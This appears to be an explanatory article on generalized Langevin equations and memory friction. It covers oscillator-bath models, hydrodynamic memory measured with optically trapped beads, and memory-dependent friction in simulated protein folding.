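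Ariel and Vanden-Eijnden's *A strong limit theorem in Kac-Zwanzig model* compares a particle in a bath of N oscillators with the equation for an infinite bath. Most earlier results had shown only that the statistics of the two agree for large N. Ariel and Vanden-Eijnden build the noise for the infinite bath from the starting values of the finite bath's oscillators, so the two paths stay close. Up to any fixed time, the mean squared difference between the paths shrinks as 1/N if high frequencies are rare enough, and more slowly otherwise.

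### A bath that does not start in equilibrium

The kernel depends only on masses and stiffnesses, so changing the starting distribution does not change the memory term. The equation of motion also remains exact. But the relation between K and the statistics of F can fail, as three examples show.

- If all the springs start unstretched and all the bath masses start at rest, F(t) is zero forever. The particle experiences friction but no random force, and someone who tried to infer the friction from the noise would wrongly conclude that there was none.
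- Suppose the bath has settled around a particle at position b, and something suddenly moves the particle to x(0). Every spring then has an average stretch of b − x(0), and the average of F(t) is (b − x(0))K(t). This is a systematic pull towards the old position, and it lasts as long as the memory does.
- If the stretches have their thermal distribution but the bath masses start at rest, the correlation of F is kT[K(t−t′) + K(t+t′)]/2. It depends on the time since the start as well as on the time difference. If K decays, the second term eventually disappears, and the noise is then what a bath at half the temperature would produce.

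Ariel and Vanden-Eijnden likewise warn that for other starting distributions the noise may not be Gaussian or have zero mean, and that the fluctuation–dissipation relation then no longer holds. *Derivation of the generalized Langevin equation in nonstationary environments* (Kawai and Komatsuzaki, 2011) extends the equation to baths whose statistics change over time.

### Few springs and recurrence

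With one spring, the kernel is K(t) = c cos ωt, which does not decay. With several frequencies, the cosines start in phase, then move out of phase and begin to cancel, so K falls. However, any finite number of cosines will eventually come close to being in phase again.

This is a case of *Poincaré recurrence*. In a mechanical system confined to a finite volume of possible states, almost every state eventually comes back arbitrarily close to where it started. Chakraborty (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives a short proof using the fact that a set of states keeps its volume as it moves. Suppose a set of states with positive volume left a region and never returned to it. The places this set occupied at successive times could not overlap, since an overlap would mean some states had returned. But infinitely many separate sets of equal volume cannot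 fit into a finite volume.

The wait for a return can be very long. Chakraborty also presents Kac's result that, for a system that explores all its possible states, the average time between returns to a region is inversely proportional to the region's share of the total volume. For example, suppose we check at regular intervals whether ten oscillators, whose frequencies have no whole-number relations, are all within a tenth of a cycle of their starting phases. Each oscillator has a 0.2 chance of being that close, so returns are on average about 10 million checks apart. At a return, K is above 80% of its initial value. For a hundred oscillators, the average gap is about 10⁷⁰ checks.

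The kernel repeats much sooner when the frequencies are evenly spaced. Kupferman and colleagues spread n frequencies between zero and a limit that grows with n. A higher limit captures more of the fast motion but leaves wider gaps between frequencies, and their error estimate is best when the limit is the cube root of n. For 500 evenly spaced frequencies, the limit is about 7.9 and the kernel repeats exactly after about 396 units of time, so a displacement of the particle acts on it again at full strength. For 5,000 frequencies, the kernel repeats after about 1,840 units. The kernel they approximate in their simulations fades over a single unit, so the finite bath is a good substitute for an infinite one until the first repeat.

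Kupferman and colleagues use random frequencies in their simulations, which avoids exact repetition. Their proof that the particle's motion approaches its motion with an infinite bath applies only to finite time intervals. For long times, they prove that averages of F over a single run approach the correct values as n grows, and their simulations suggest that averages of the particle's motion do too.

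Ariel and Vanden-Eijnden also bound the error in the kernel. If one draws N frequencies at random and gives each spring a stiffness of K(0)/N, the mean squared error in K is at most 2K(0)²/N, so for 10,000 springs the root-mean-square error is at most 1.4% of K(0). The bound holds at any time one picks in advance, however late. This is consistent with recurrence because each random bath has its recurrences at different times, so few baths have one at any particular time.

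### From the spectrum to the kernel

For an infinite bath, one replaces the sum over springs with an integral over frequencies. Zwanzig says that the only serious effect is to remove the recurrences. The form of the kernel then depends on how the total stiffness is distributed over frequency:

| Stiffness per unit of frequency | Kernel K(t) |
|---|---|
| all at one frequency ω | cos ωt, which never fades |
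| constant up to a high cutoff | a narrow spike at t = 0, which acts as ordinary friction |
| proportional to 1/(α² + ω²) | exp(−αt) |
| proportional to 1/√ω | 1/√t |
| a Gaussian centred on zero | a Gaussian in t |

Zwanzig works out the case of constant stiffness. With a cutoff frequency ω_c, the kernel K is proportional to sin(ω_c t)/t. If the particle's momentum hardly changes during a time 1/ω_c, the memory term reduces to a friction force −ζv, where ζ is the area under K from zero to infinity. Since K is symmetric about t = 0, ζ is half the area under the whole spike, a factor of two that is easy to miss. For the same spike, Chakraborty obtains half the friction that Ganguly and Mukherjee (2025) do in *A generalized framework for viscous and non-viscous damping models*, and Chakraborty's value is correct for a symmetric spike.

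Ganguly and Mukherjee derive kernels like the last three in the table. Engineers were already using such kernels for materials whose damping force depends on past velocities, but had chosen them to fit the materials' behaviour, without deriving them from a mechanism. The bath model provides a mechanism, though not necessarily the one at work in these materials.

Choosing the frequencies and couplings cannot give the kernel every form, because a spring cannot have negative stiffness. A kernel that is constant up to some time and zero afterwards, for instance, would require negative weights at some frequencies, so no bath of this kind can produce it. Zwanzig's textbook therefore overstates slightly when it says that a suitable choice can give the kernel any form.

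### One variable in place of the bath

An exponential kernel has a property that most others lack. Write it as K(t) = (ζ/τ) exp(−t/τ), where τ is the memory time and ζ is again the area under the kernel. Let R be the total force from the bath, which is the memory term plus F. The derivative of an exponential is proportional to the exponential itself, so the memory integral obeys a simple differential equation of its own. So does a Gaussian F with an exponentially fading correlation, apart from a random input. Together they give

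M dv/dt = −U′(x) + R

dR/dt = −R/τ − (ζ/τ)v + ξ(t)

where the noise ξ at one instant is uncorrelated with its value at any other, and is just strong enough to keep the mean square of R at kTζ/τ. The integral over the past has disappeared, and x, v and R together are Markovian. Kupferman and colleagues prove that the particle in their finite bath approaches the solution of these equations as the number of springs grows. One extra variable has replaced the whole bath.

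These are also the equations for a particle on a single spring of stiffness ζ/τ whose far end moves through a thick liquid with friction coefficient ζ. If the memory time τ is short, the spring is stiff, so the particle and the far end move almost together. If it is long, the spring is soft, so the particle can oscillate before the far end has moved much.

Suppose M and ζ are both 1, there is no potential, and the particle starts with a velocity of 1. The memoryless equation predicts an average velocity of exp(−t) for any value of τ. With τ = 0.01, the true average velocity at t = 1 is 0.368, which matches the prediction to three decimal places. With τ = 10, it is 0.95 at t = 1, because the soft spring has hardly begun to pull. It crosses zero at about t = 5.5 and reaches −0.60 at about t = 10, when the particle is moving back towards its starting point. In both cases the particle ends up,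 on average, exactly 1 unit from where it started, as the memoryless equation predicts. The average final displacement depends only on the area under the kernel, so measuring it would not reveal the memory.

The same method works for other kernels. Kupferman and colleagues note that a sum of r exponentials needs r extra variables. *Generalized Langevin Equation with a Non-Linear Potential of Mean Force* (2022) uses a similar method for a kernel that oscillates as it decays. A kernel such as 1/√t is not a finite sum of exponentials, so no finite number of such variables reproduces it exactly. But a few exponentials can often approximate a more complicated kernel, as *Memory corrections to Markovian Langevin dynamics* (2024) also describes.

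Whether a system has memory therefore depends on the variables used to describe it. A description of the particle and its springs that includes every position and momentum has neither memory nor noise. One that uses only x, v and R has noise but no memory, and one that uses only x and v has both. The first of the two equations gives R = M dv/dt + U′(x), so anyone who knows the potential and can measure the particle's acceleration can calculate R. The earlier velocities then provide no further information about the particle's future.

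The kernel also gives little information about what the bath is made of. An infinite set of frictionless oscillators and a single spring dragging through a liquid can give the particle exactly the same kernel and noise, so no record of the particle's motion, however long, would be enough to distinguish them.

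## A heavy particle in a fluid, and when memory can be dropped

A grain in water is harder to treat than a particle on springs because the water molecules also push on one another, so nobody can solve for them one at a time. Yet Langevin's equation, which has no memory, has described such grains well for over a century. The memory kernel has to meet a few conditions for this to work. The kernel for a grain in a liquid meets only some of them, and experimenters have measured the resulting departures from Langevin's equation.

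### From memory to friction

With no outside force, the equation for the grain's velocity is

m dv/dt = −∫ K(s) v(t−s) ds + F(t)

with s running from 0 to t. If the kernel K fades within a time τ in which v hardly changes, one can take v outside the integral, as with x in the two-variable example. Once t is well past τ, and provided the area under K is finite, this leaves

m dv/dt = −ζv + F(t), where ζ = ∫ K(s) ds from 0 to infinity

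Keeping the next term in the approximation, v(t−s) ≈ v(t) − s dv/dt, gives an estimate of the error. The term adds (∫ sK(s) ds) dv/dt to the right-hand side, which effectively changes the grain's mass. For an exponential kernel, the mass drops from m to m − ζτ. The relative error is therefore τ divided by m/ζ, the time friction takes to slow the grain. Increasing the grain's mass lengthens m/ζ without changing the fluid, which is why textbooks assume a heavy particle. The estimate also requires ∫ sK(s) ds to be finite, which is a stronger condition than a finite area under K.

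The autocorrelation function of F is kT K(t), by the second fluctuation–dissipation theorem. If K is a narrow spike, F is correlated with itself only over very short times, and a modeller can replace F with *white noise*, which has no correlation between different instants. White noise, like white light, has equal strength at all frequencies, and noise with any other spectrum is called *coloured*.

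The theorem also gives a formula for the friction:

ζ = (1/kT) ∫ ⟨F(s)F(0)⟩ ds

This is a *Green–Kubo formula*. In the 1950s Melville Green and Ryogo Kubo expressed viscosity, electrical conductivity and similar coefficients as time integrals of equilibrium autocorrelation functions. One can use such a formula to compute the friction from an equilibrium simulation, without pulling the grain through the fluid.

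### The plateau problem

The F in this formula evolves under the orthogonal dynamics, whereas an ordinary simulation gives the actual force on the grain, f = m dv/dt. The two are equal at the start and stay close while the velocity has barely changed. But using f in the Green–Kubo formula, and integrating for long enough, always gives a friction of zero. The integral of f from 0 to T is m[v(T) − v(0)], so

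∫ ⟨f(t)f(0)⟩ dt = m⟨v(T)f(0)⟩ − m⟨v(0)f(0)⟩

The last average is zero in equilibrium, because otherwise ⟨v²⟩ would be changing. The other average goes to zero as T grows, because the velocity becomes uncorrelated with the initial force.

If Langevin's equation holds, the integral up to time T, divided by kT, rises to nearly ζ within the memory time and then falls as ζ exp(−ζT/m). *Understanding and modeling polymers* (2022) describes the usual workaround of plotting the integral against T and reading off the friction where the curve is flat. This works if the time scales are well separated, although the choice of T remains somewhat heuristic. With an exponential kernel whose memory time is a hundredth of m/ζ, the curve peaks at 96% of the true friction. When the memory time is a tenth of m/ζ, the curve peaks at 83% and has no flat stretch.

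A better remedy is to hold the particle's momentum fixed during the simulation. The force then cannot change the velocity, which removes the cause of the integral's decay. In the spring model, the force on a clamped particle is exactly F. *Revisiting the Green-Kubo relation for friction in nanofluidics* (2024) uses a similar constraint for a liquid sliding along a solid wall, where the resolved variable is the liquid's momentum. There the plateau problem is worst for very thin films and for surfaces that attract the liquid strongly. This fits the formula above, because a thin film has little mass and a strongly attracting surface causes a lot of friction, and both make m/ζ short. The constraint removes the plateau problem, but the friction it gives is that of the whole system, not of the surface alone.

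### Momentum that comes back

Molecules in a liquid collide about 10¹² times a second, and a bead about a micrometre across keeps its velocity for about a microsecond, a million times longer than the time between collisions. Even with this separation of timescales, Langevin's equation is not nearly exact, because the liquid also keeps the momentum that the bead gives it.

Collisions between molecules conserve momentum. When the bead slows down, its momentum goes into the nearby liquid and spreads outwards through viscosity, reaching a distance of about √(νt) after time t, where ν (nu) is the viscosity divided by the liquid's density. The momentum is then shared by a volume of about (νt)^(3/2), so the liquid there moves at a speed proportional to t^(−3/2) and carries the bead along in its original direction. The bead's velocity autocorrelation function therefore falls as t^(−3/2), more slowly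 than any exponential.

The time the flow takes to spread across one bead radius a is τ_f = a²/ν. It has to be compared with the time τ_p = m/ζ over which friction slows the bead. For a sphere, ζ is 6π times the viscosity times the radius, which gives

τ_f/τ_p = 9ρ_f/2ρ_p

where ρ_f and ρ_p are the densities of the fluid and the sphere. The radius cancels, so a bigger bead is no better separated from its liquid than a small one. The density has to be high, and no ordinary material is dense enough. For a gold sphere in water the ratio is still 0.23, and for a glass-like bead with twice the density of water it is 2.25, so the liquid's memory outlasts the bead's own. In air the same bead has a ratio of about 0.003, and there Langevin's equation is very good.

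The equation for a sphere in a liquid is known. In the form that Boynewicz, Thumann and Raizen (2025), in *Observation of Super-ballistic Brownian Motion in Liquid*, use, and without an outside force, it is

M dv/dt = −ζv − ζ√(τ_f/π) ∫ (dv/ds)/√(t−s) ds + F(t)

with s running over all past times. M is the mass of the sphere plus half the mass of the liquid it displaces. The integral, known as the Basset–Boussinesq force, depends on past accelerations. A sphere that has just started moving has to drag still liquid with it, and the resistance falls as the flow builds up. Held at constant speed, the sphere meets a friction of ζ(1 + √(τ_f/πt)) at time t after it started. That is 56% above the final value at t = τ_f, and still 5.6% above it at 100τ_f.

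The same force can be written as a kernel K(s) acting on past velocities. This kernel has a sharp positive spike at s = 0, followed by a negative tail proportional to s^(−3/2). The tail is negative because liquid that the sphere set moving earlier now pushes the sphere onwards. The area under the kernel is finite and equals ζ, so the friction coefficient is still well defined. But ∫ sK(s) ds is infinite, so the error estimate for dropping memory no longer holds, and there is no time τ after which the kernel can be ignored.

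At late times the equation gives an autocorrelation function of

⟨v(t)v(0)⟩ ≈ (kT/ζ) √(τ_f/4π) t^(−3/2)

For the glass-like bead, the correlation at 100τ_p is about 0.05% of its initial value. That's small, but Langevin's equation predicts 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright found the slow decay in computer simulations before anyone saw it in a laboratory. They simulated hard spheres in three dimensions and hard discs in two, and reported in 1970 that the velocity autocorrelation function fell as t^(−3/2) for spheres and as 1/t for discs. The particles they followed were molecules of the fluid, with no extra mass or size. They found a vortex around a moving particle, and its strength agreed with a calculation that treats the fluid as continuous. The result for discs is more damaging to the Markovian approximation. The diffusion coefficient equals the area under the velocity autocorrelation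 function, and the area under 1/t is infinite, so the coefficient has no finite value in two dimensions.

### Measurements on single beads

A focused laser beam can hold a micrometre-sized bead near its centre, as a weak spring would, and the light the bead scatters reveals its position. Around 2010, such *optical traps* became fast enough to test the theory directly.

Huang, Lukic and colleagues (2010), in *Direct observation of ballistic Brownian motion on a single particle*, tracked beads between 0.5 and 3.5 micrometres across. For a 1-micrometre silica bead in water, they could resolve motion over 40 nanoseconds, in which the bead moved less than the width of an atom. They also compared 2.5-micrometre beads of polystyrene and of silica, which is nearly twice as dense. At 0.07τ_f the beads' mean squared displacements, each scaled by its value for ordinary diffusion, differed by a factor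 of two. After about 2τ_f, or 3 microseconds, they coincided, so from then on the liquid's inertia governed the motion and the bead's density made no difference.

They also made the first measurement of the velocity autocorrelation function of a single Brownian particle, a 2-micrometre resin bead. The function fell roughly exponentially at first and then as a power law. It was negative between 10 and 300 microseconds because the trap, not the liquid, pulled the bead back and reversed its velocity. The trap's pull limits how much of the power-law tail the experiment can show.

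Franosch, Grimm and colleagues (2011), in *Resonances arising from hydrodynamic memory in Brownian motion*, measured the fluctuating force on a bead by recording its position in a stiff trap. At long times, the trap's pull is much larger than the friction, so the bead's displacement is nearly proportional to the fluctuating force. The review *Brownian motion at short time scales* (2012) calls this way of measuring the force the key insight of the experiment. They used resin beads with radii of 1.0 and 1.5 micrometres in acetone, which is less viscous than water, with τ_p about 1 microsecond and τ_f about 3 microseconds. Each recording lasted about 50 seconds, at a million positions a second.

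Without memory, the position autocorrelation function of a trapped bead would decay exponentially and stay positive. The measured function crossed zero, became negative and then faded as t^(−3/2), matching the theory over two decades in time and three in signal. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem therefore requires the fluctuating force to have the same negative tail as the kernel. The force has more power at high frequencies. By George Stokes's nineteenth-century formula for the friction on an oscillating sphere, its power at an angular frequency of 1/τ_f is 71% higher than at low frequencies. Together with a stiff enough trap, this produced a resonance, with the bead fluctuating most strongly at a particular frequency, although a bead in a viscous liquid should have no resonance.

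According to *Extended Kramers-Moyal analysis applied to optical trapping* (2012), the liquid's memory affects a trapped bead on time scales from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, reaching the time scale of the trap itself.

Memory matters less when the bead is observed over longer times. For an untrapped bead with τ_f of 1 microsecond, the mean squared displacement after 100 microseconds is about 11% below the memoryless value 2Dt, where D = kT/ζ is the diffusion coefficient. After a thirtieth of a second, the time between frames in an ordinary film, it is 0.6% below. A memoryless equation is therefore accurate enough for the position of a bead filmed through a microscope, but not for its velocity measured over microseconds. One could instead add the flow of the liquid to the resolved variables, as the force R replaced the springs, but the flow is a whole field rather than a single number.

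### Coloured but Gaussian

Boynewicz and colleagues isolated the fluctuating force by trapping a barium titanate bead 6.8 micrometres across in acetone and selecting the moments when its speed was below 1% of the typical speed. Friction and the trap hardly act on a bead that starts almost at rest, so its early motion comes almost entirely from the fluctuating force. White noise would make the mean squared displacement grow as t³, as an earlier experiment had found for a bead in air. The coloured noise of a liquid should make it grow as t^(5/2), and the measurements matched this at short times.

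They then found that, after 7.5 microseconds, the displacements' deviations from the average path closely followed a Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation 97% of the predicted value. Boynewicz and colleagues leave open whether finer time resolution would reveal departures from it. On these time scales, the noise in a liquid is clearly not white, but it appears to be Gaussian.

The same experiment clarifies when the fluctuating force is correlated with the initial velocity. The two are uncorrelated in Mori's derivation but correlated in the equation for the sphere above, where the memory reaches back into the infinite past. This is because earlier pushes contribute to the bead's velocity at time zero, and later pushes are correlated with those earlier ones. Averaged over moments when the bead has a given velocity, the force afterwards is nonzero and exactly cancels the contribution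 to the memory from before time zero. One can therefore start the integral at time zero, add the friction due to a sudden start at the given velocity, and use a force that is uncorrelated with that velocity. The measured average paths for three initial speeds agreed with this version, and the spread around them was the same for all three.

### When the fast part becomes white noise

The argument for replacing memory with friction was informal, but mathematicians have proved versions of it. In a 2004 review, Givon, Kupferman and Stuart, in *Extracting macroscopic dynamics*, collect simple systems whose large-scale behaviour one can work out explicitly from the full equations. A typical case is

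dx/dt = a(x) + h(x) y/ε

where x is the slow resolved variable, ε (epsilon) is a small number, and y is a fast quantity that changes over times of about ε². In a unit of time y delivers about 1/ε² separate pushes, each moving x by about ε. Random pushes of this size and number add up to a displacement of about 1. If the factor 1/ε were missing, the pushes would average out as ε shrank, leaving an ordinary equation without noise.

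The theorems assume that y averages to zero and that it *mixes*: whatever state the fast variables start from, apart from negligible exceptions, they settle into the same statistics and forget the start. They must do so quickly enough for the integral

D = ∫ ⟨y(s)y(0)⟩ ds

to be finite, with s measured in y's own fast time. This is a Green–Kubo integral again. A correlation that decays as 1/t, like the one for hard discs, fails the condition.

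As ε goes to zero, the statistics of x over any fixed stretch of time approach those of

dx = [a(x) + D h(x) h′(x)] dt + √(2D) h(x) dW

where dW is a white-noise kick, Gaussian and independent of the present x. *Stochastic model reduction for slow-fast systems with moderate time-scale separation* (2018) lists proofs from 1966 onwards for fast variables that are themselves random, and from 2011 onwards for deterministic chaotic ones, which are closer to molecules. All of them concern an infinite separation of time scales. They don't say how large the error is for a given system.

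The term D h h′ is a drift that was not in the original equation. Take a = 0 and h(x) = x. Ordinary calculus gives x(t) = x(0) exp(Y), where Y is the sum of all the pushes so far. Y has mean zero and variance 2Dt, so the average of exp(Y) is exp(Dt). So x grows on average, although the pushes go up as often as down. This happens because each push lasts a short while, so an upward push raises x and strengthens the rest of that push, while a downward push lowers x and weakens the rest. The effect remains when the pushes are made shorter, because they must also become stronger. White-noise kicks that are independent of the present x leave out this effect, so the equation needs the extra drift.

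The correction depends on more than the noise strength. A bead has more friction closer to a wall, so ζ depends on its position x. Eliminating the bead's velocity gives a drift of kT d(1/ζ)/dx away from the wall. This is twice what the formula above would give for noise of the same strength, because the formula assumes that y is unaffected by x, whereas the bead's friction depends on x. Without any correction, the white-noise equation would make beads collect near the wall, where they move slowly, but in equilibrium with no outside force they are spread evenly.

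If x drives the fast variables, their response also adds a drift, such as the decay at rate 1/γ in the two-variable example.

*Stochastic Climate Theory* (2016) says that noise can stand in for unresolved variables when there is time-scale separation or weak coupling to a large system. For the first case, it appeals to the *central limit theorem*, by which a sum of many independent contributions is approximately Gaussian. Widder and Schilling object that the theorem is not enough to show that the fluctuating term is Gaussian. Both have a point, but about different quantities. The force accumulated over a long time is a sum of many nearly independent pieces, so it becomes Gaussian. The force at a single moment need not be Gaussian, and a model with coloured noise describes the force at every moment. In the second case, the force can be Gaussian at each moment because many weak sources contribute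 to it at once. The bath of springs is an example, and its memory can be arbitrarily long.

### Three approximations to check separately

Modellers often go from the exact equation to Langevin's in one step, which hides three different assumptions.

- *Dropping the memory* requires a kernel with a finite area and a resolved variable that barely changes while the kernel fades. The memory term then turns into friction or another drift, and deleting it outright is a mistake. A long tail in the kernel can spoil the prediction at late times even if the area is finite. One practical test is whether a memoryless model fitted at one time interval still predicts correctly at longer ones.
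- *Making the noise white* requires the fluctuating term to lose its correlations before the resolved variable responds. In equilibrium this goes together with dropping the memory, and doing only one of the two gives the wrong temperature. With an exponential kernel whose memory time equals m/ζ, white noise combined with the full memory term doubles the mean squared velocity, and coloured noise combined with plain friction halves it. If the strength of the noise depends on the resolved variable, the drift needs a correction too.
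- *Making the noise Gaussian* concerns the sizes of the pushes and not their timing. It requires many weak sources acting at once, or many independent pushes within the shortest time of interest. The bead in acetone had coloured noise that was Gaussian. A particle in a very thin gas, hit now and then by a single molecule, has noise that is nearly white but far from Gaussian. Gaussian noise of the right strength would still reproduce its velocity autocorrelation function, so a match there does not test this assumption. The error would show up in rare large changes of velocity.

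## Protein folding followed along one coordinate

Fluid mechanics gives a formula for the memory kernel of a sphere in a liquid, but no such formula exists for a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a compact shape in water. Researchers instead extract the kernel from simulations that follow every atom. Much of this work comes from Roland Netz's group at the Free University of Berlin, which mainly studies whether memory changes how long a protein takes to fold.

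The resolved variable is a *reaction coordinate*, a number that tracks the progress of folding. A common choice, which Héry and colleagues used for villin, is the fraction of native contacts that are in place. Tepper, Héry and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics*, count two amino acids as a native contact if they are at least five places apart along the chain but within 0.9 nanometres of each other in the folded protein. The contact is in place while the distance between them is below about 1.6 times its value in the folded protein. In their six proteins, the fraction is about 0.75 in the folded state and between 0.3 and 0.55 in the unfolded state.

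### From a trajectory to a kernel

Most of these studies use the equation

m dv/dt = −W′(x) − ∫ K(t−s) v(s) ds + F(t)

where x is the coordinate, v its rate of change and W the potential of mean force, or free-energy profile. This is the mixture of a nonlinear force and a linear memory term that Glatzel and Schilling showed to be inexact in general, so its success has to be tested case by case.

Dalton, Klimek and colleagues (2024), in *Memory and Friction*, review how to find its terms. One computes x for every saved frame of the simulation. A histogram of the values gives W, and the mean squared velocity gives the effective mass, m = kT/⟨v²⟩. As with Mori's equation, multiplying by x(0) and averaging over many starting times then removes F. After an integration by parts, what remains is

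∫ G(t−s) ⟨v(s)v(0)⟩ ds = ⟨x(0)W′(x(t))⟩ − m⟨v(t)v(0)⟩

where G(t) is the area under the kernel K up to time t. The trajectory provides everything here except G. This is again a Volterra equation, and differentiating its solution G gives K. But G is also informative on its own, because it levels off at the total friction ζ once the memory has faded.

The Berlin group fits the kernel with a sum of exponentials and gives each exponential an extra variable, like the force R in the spring model. Simulating x and these few variables takes far less computation than simulating every atom, so one can simulate the model protein folding many times.

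The other main route is constrained dynamics, which Hijón and co-workers developed as a practical tool in 2010. It holds the coordinate x fixed, records the fluctuating force on it, and computes the friction from that force's autocorrelation function. This avoids the Volterra equation and gives a separate friction for each value of x. But except in special cases such as the bath of springs, constrained dynamics approximates the orthogonal dynamics well only if x barely moves while everything else relaxes, which may not be true of proteins.

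### Why memory changes the time to cross a barrier

The free-energy profile of a fast-folding protein typically has two wells, one for the unfolded state and one for the folded state, separated by a barrier. The *mean first-passage time* is the average time a protein starting in one state takes to reach a chosen point, such as the top of the barrier or the other state. In Hendrik Kramers's 1940 theory, which has no memory, this time grows exponentially with the barrier height and is proportional to the friction when friction is strong.

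One might expect Kramers's theory to hold whenever memory fades long before a typical crossing. In their review, Dalton and colleagues show that this is wrong. They simulate a particle in a double well with a barrier of 3kT and a single-exponential kernel with memory time τ. The natural unit of time is the *diffusion time*, ζL²/kT, which is roughly how long the particle would take to diffuse from a well to the barrier if the profile were flat. They also give a formula that matches the simulations, and for their particle, whose inertia is very small, it yields these values:

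| Memory time τ (in diffusion times) | Mean crossing time (in diffusion times) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 81 |

At τ = 0.1, the memory lasts only a thirty-fourth of the mean crossing time, yet it cuts that time by more than half. The particle spends nearly all its time waiting in a well and then crosses quickly, so friction during the crossing matters more than friction during the wait. If the friction is pictured as a spring dragging through a thick liquid, the far end of the spring lags behind during a quick crossing, and the liquid has less time to resist than it would during slow, steady motion. The particle is therefore less likely to be turned back near the top of the barrier.

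A long memory has the opposite effect because the spring is soft. The particle oscillates in its well many times before the spring's far end moves much. At angular frequency ω its effective friction is only ζ/(1 + ω²τ²), so it exchanges energy with its surroundings very slowly. A particle with too little energy to cross therefore waits a long time to gain enough. In this range, the crossing time grows as τ².

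### Folding times with and without memory

In 2021 Cihan Ayaz and colleagues in the Berlin group simulated a peptide of nine alanines that coils into a single helix. Their coordinate was the average length of the hydrogen bonds between amino acids four places apart, which is about 0.3 nanometres in the helix. *Accurate Memory Kernel Extraction from Discretized Time-Series Data* (2024) describes the simulation as 10 microseconds long and uses it to test how leaving out frames affects the kernel.

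*Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins* (Klimek, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed this peptide along with three proteins. The peptide's highest barrier is only 1.3 kT, but its kernel needs five exponentials, each with a decay time about nine times the previous one, so the longest memory time is several thousand times the shortest. A model with this kernel reproduced the coordinate's mean squared displacement at every time examined, whereas a model with the same free-energy profile and total friction but no memory was correct only at long times.

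For larger proteins, the group used simulations that David Shaw's laboratory had run on Anton, a supercomputer built for this purpose. *Fast protein folding is governed by memory-dependent friction* (Dalton, Ayaz and colleagues, 2022) analyses eight proteins with between 10 and 80 amino acids. The simulations lasted from about 100 microseconds to 3 milliseconds, long enough for each protein to fold and unfold repeatedly.

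One of the eight, a designed protein named α3D, has 73 amino acids. Its unfolded state is at x = 0.51, its folded state at 0.75 and the top of the barrier at 0.66. The barrier is 1.8 kT high from the unfolded side and 3.2 kT from the folded side. The protein folds or unfolds every few tens of microseconds, but G levels off only after about 10 microseconds, so the memory time is not much shorter than the folding time.

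Across the eight proteins, the average memory time ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the diffusion time. It was usually shorter than the folding or unfolding time, and at most comparable to it. In every protein, the time from last leaving a well to reaching the top of the barrier was shorter than the memory time, by a factor of up to about 100. A protein's motion as it crosses the barrier therefore still depends on how it moved in the well.

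Dalton and colleagues then compared the eight folding times and eight unfolding times with theoretical predictions based on the free-energy profile and friction from the simulations. Proteins folded and unfolded up to ten times faster than the memoryless theory predicted. A formula with several memory times gave the best predictions. The simulated times are uncertain because α3D completed only 12 folding and unfolding events in 707 microseconds. Averaging a dozen random waiting times leaves an uncertainty of about 30%, far too small to explain a factor of ten.

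The speed-up is consistent with the table, in which a memory time equal to the diffusion time slows the crossing tenfold, because the table is for a kernel with a single exponential. In a kernel with many memory times, the slowest parts dominate the average, while the fast parts still let the coordinate exchange energy with its surroundings. The average memory time is therefore not enough to predict whether memory speeds up folding or slows it down.

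The analysis also changes the usual picture of what makes a protein slow to fold. Friction grew roughly as the chain length to the power 2.8, so doubling the length would make the friction about seven times larger. Barrier heights showed no clear relation to chain length.

Klimek and colleagues give a different account of the speed-up, although the two author groups overlap. They write that their proteins' diffusion times are much longer than the memory times, which makes any speed-up insignificant. For λ-repressor, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria, they fitted a memoryless model with position-dependent friction to the simulated unfolding times. It predicted the longest folding times well but not the shorter first-passage times, which the model with memory matched.

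The two comparisons set the friction differently. Dalton and colleagues take it from the area under the kernel, so any speed-up due to memory appears as an error in the memoryless prediction. Klimek and colleagues fit it to the observed unfolding times, so the fitted friction can come out too low and compensate for the speed-up. This may explain why a memoryless model can give the right folding time in one study and a time ten times too long in the other. The two papers also disagree on how long the memory lasts compared with diffusion, which the difference in method doesn't settle.

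### Should the kernel depend on position?

Friction might well depend on x, because a folded protein is compact and its parts rub against one another more than those of a loose chain. But according to Tepper and colleagues, the Berlin group's work on the alanine peptide had shown that fitting a memoryless model to a process with memory can make friction appear to vary with position when the real cause is memory.

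Tepper and colleagues therefore let the memory kernel K(t−s, x(s)) depend on both the time lag and the earlier position. They extract this kernel and a position-dependent mass for six of Shaw's proteins, solving a separate Volterra equation for each narrow range of x. To separate the equations, they assume that x stays near its starting value while the correlations last. Vroylandt and Monmarché avoid this assumption by writing the position dependence as a sum of chosen functions and solving for all the coefficients together.

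Friction was highest in the folded state in five of the six proteins, all except λ-repressor. Tepper and colleagues then simulated their model and compared its first-passage times with those from the original simulations. For villin, the WW domain and Trp-cage, three small proteins whose friction varies strongly with x, their model was clearly more accurate than the one with constant mass and a constant kernel. The two models did about equally well for α3D and protein G, and the simpler one did slightly better for λ-repressor, perhaps because its errors cancelled.

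This is good evidence against the simplest model, but weaker evidence for a position-dependent kernel. A third model, with a position-dependent mass and a constant kernel, did almost as well as the full one. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the mass. The third model and the full one are both exact until one replaces the fluctuating force with Gaussian noise, so the small difference between them may come from numerical error or the noise model.

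The time scales also conflict. Tepper and colleagues could resolve their kernels for at most 40 nanoseconds, and their slower memory times range from 1.4 to 54 nanoseconds. The constant kernel of α3D takes about 10 microseconds to decay. Dalton and colleagues use this long memory to defend a constant kernel, arguing that if memory outlasts the crossing, different kernels on the two sides of the barrier would blur into one. The same long memory would undermine the assumption that x stays near its starting value while the correlations last. Yet the two models predict the folding times of α3D about equally well, so folding times alone are not enough to choose between them.

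*Position-dependent friction in protein folding from a GLE* (2026) derives position-dependent friction from yet another projection, based on a localised distribution that changes over time. Héry and colleagues showed that different exact equations can have different kernels for the same motion. Whether a protein's friction varies with position may therefore depend on which equation one chooses.

### Does a fitted kernel predict anything new?

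Widder and Schilling object to fitted Mori equations with Gaussian noise because there is a simpler way to generate equivalent trajectories. Suppose the initial value of x and the noise are both Gaussian. Because the equation is linear, its solution is also Gaussian, and the mean and autocorrelation function determine all the statistics of a stationary Gaussian process. The fitted equation reproduces the autocorrelation function it was fitted to. One could therefore draw trajectories directly from a Gaussian distribution with that autocorrelation function, which also adds less numerical error.

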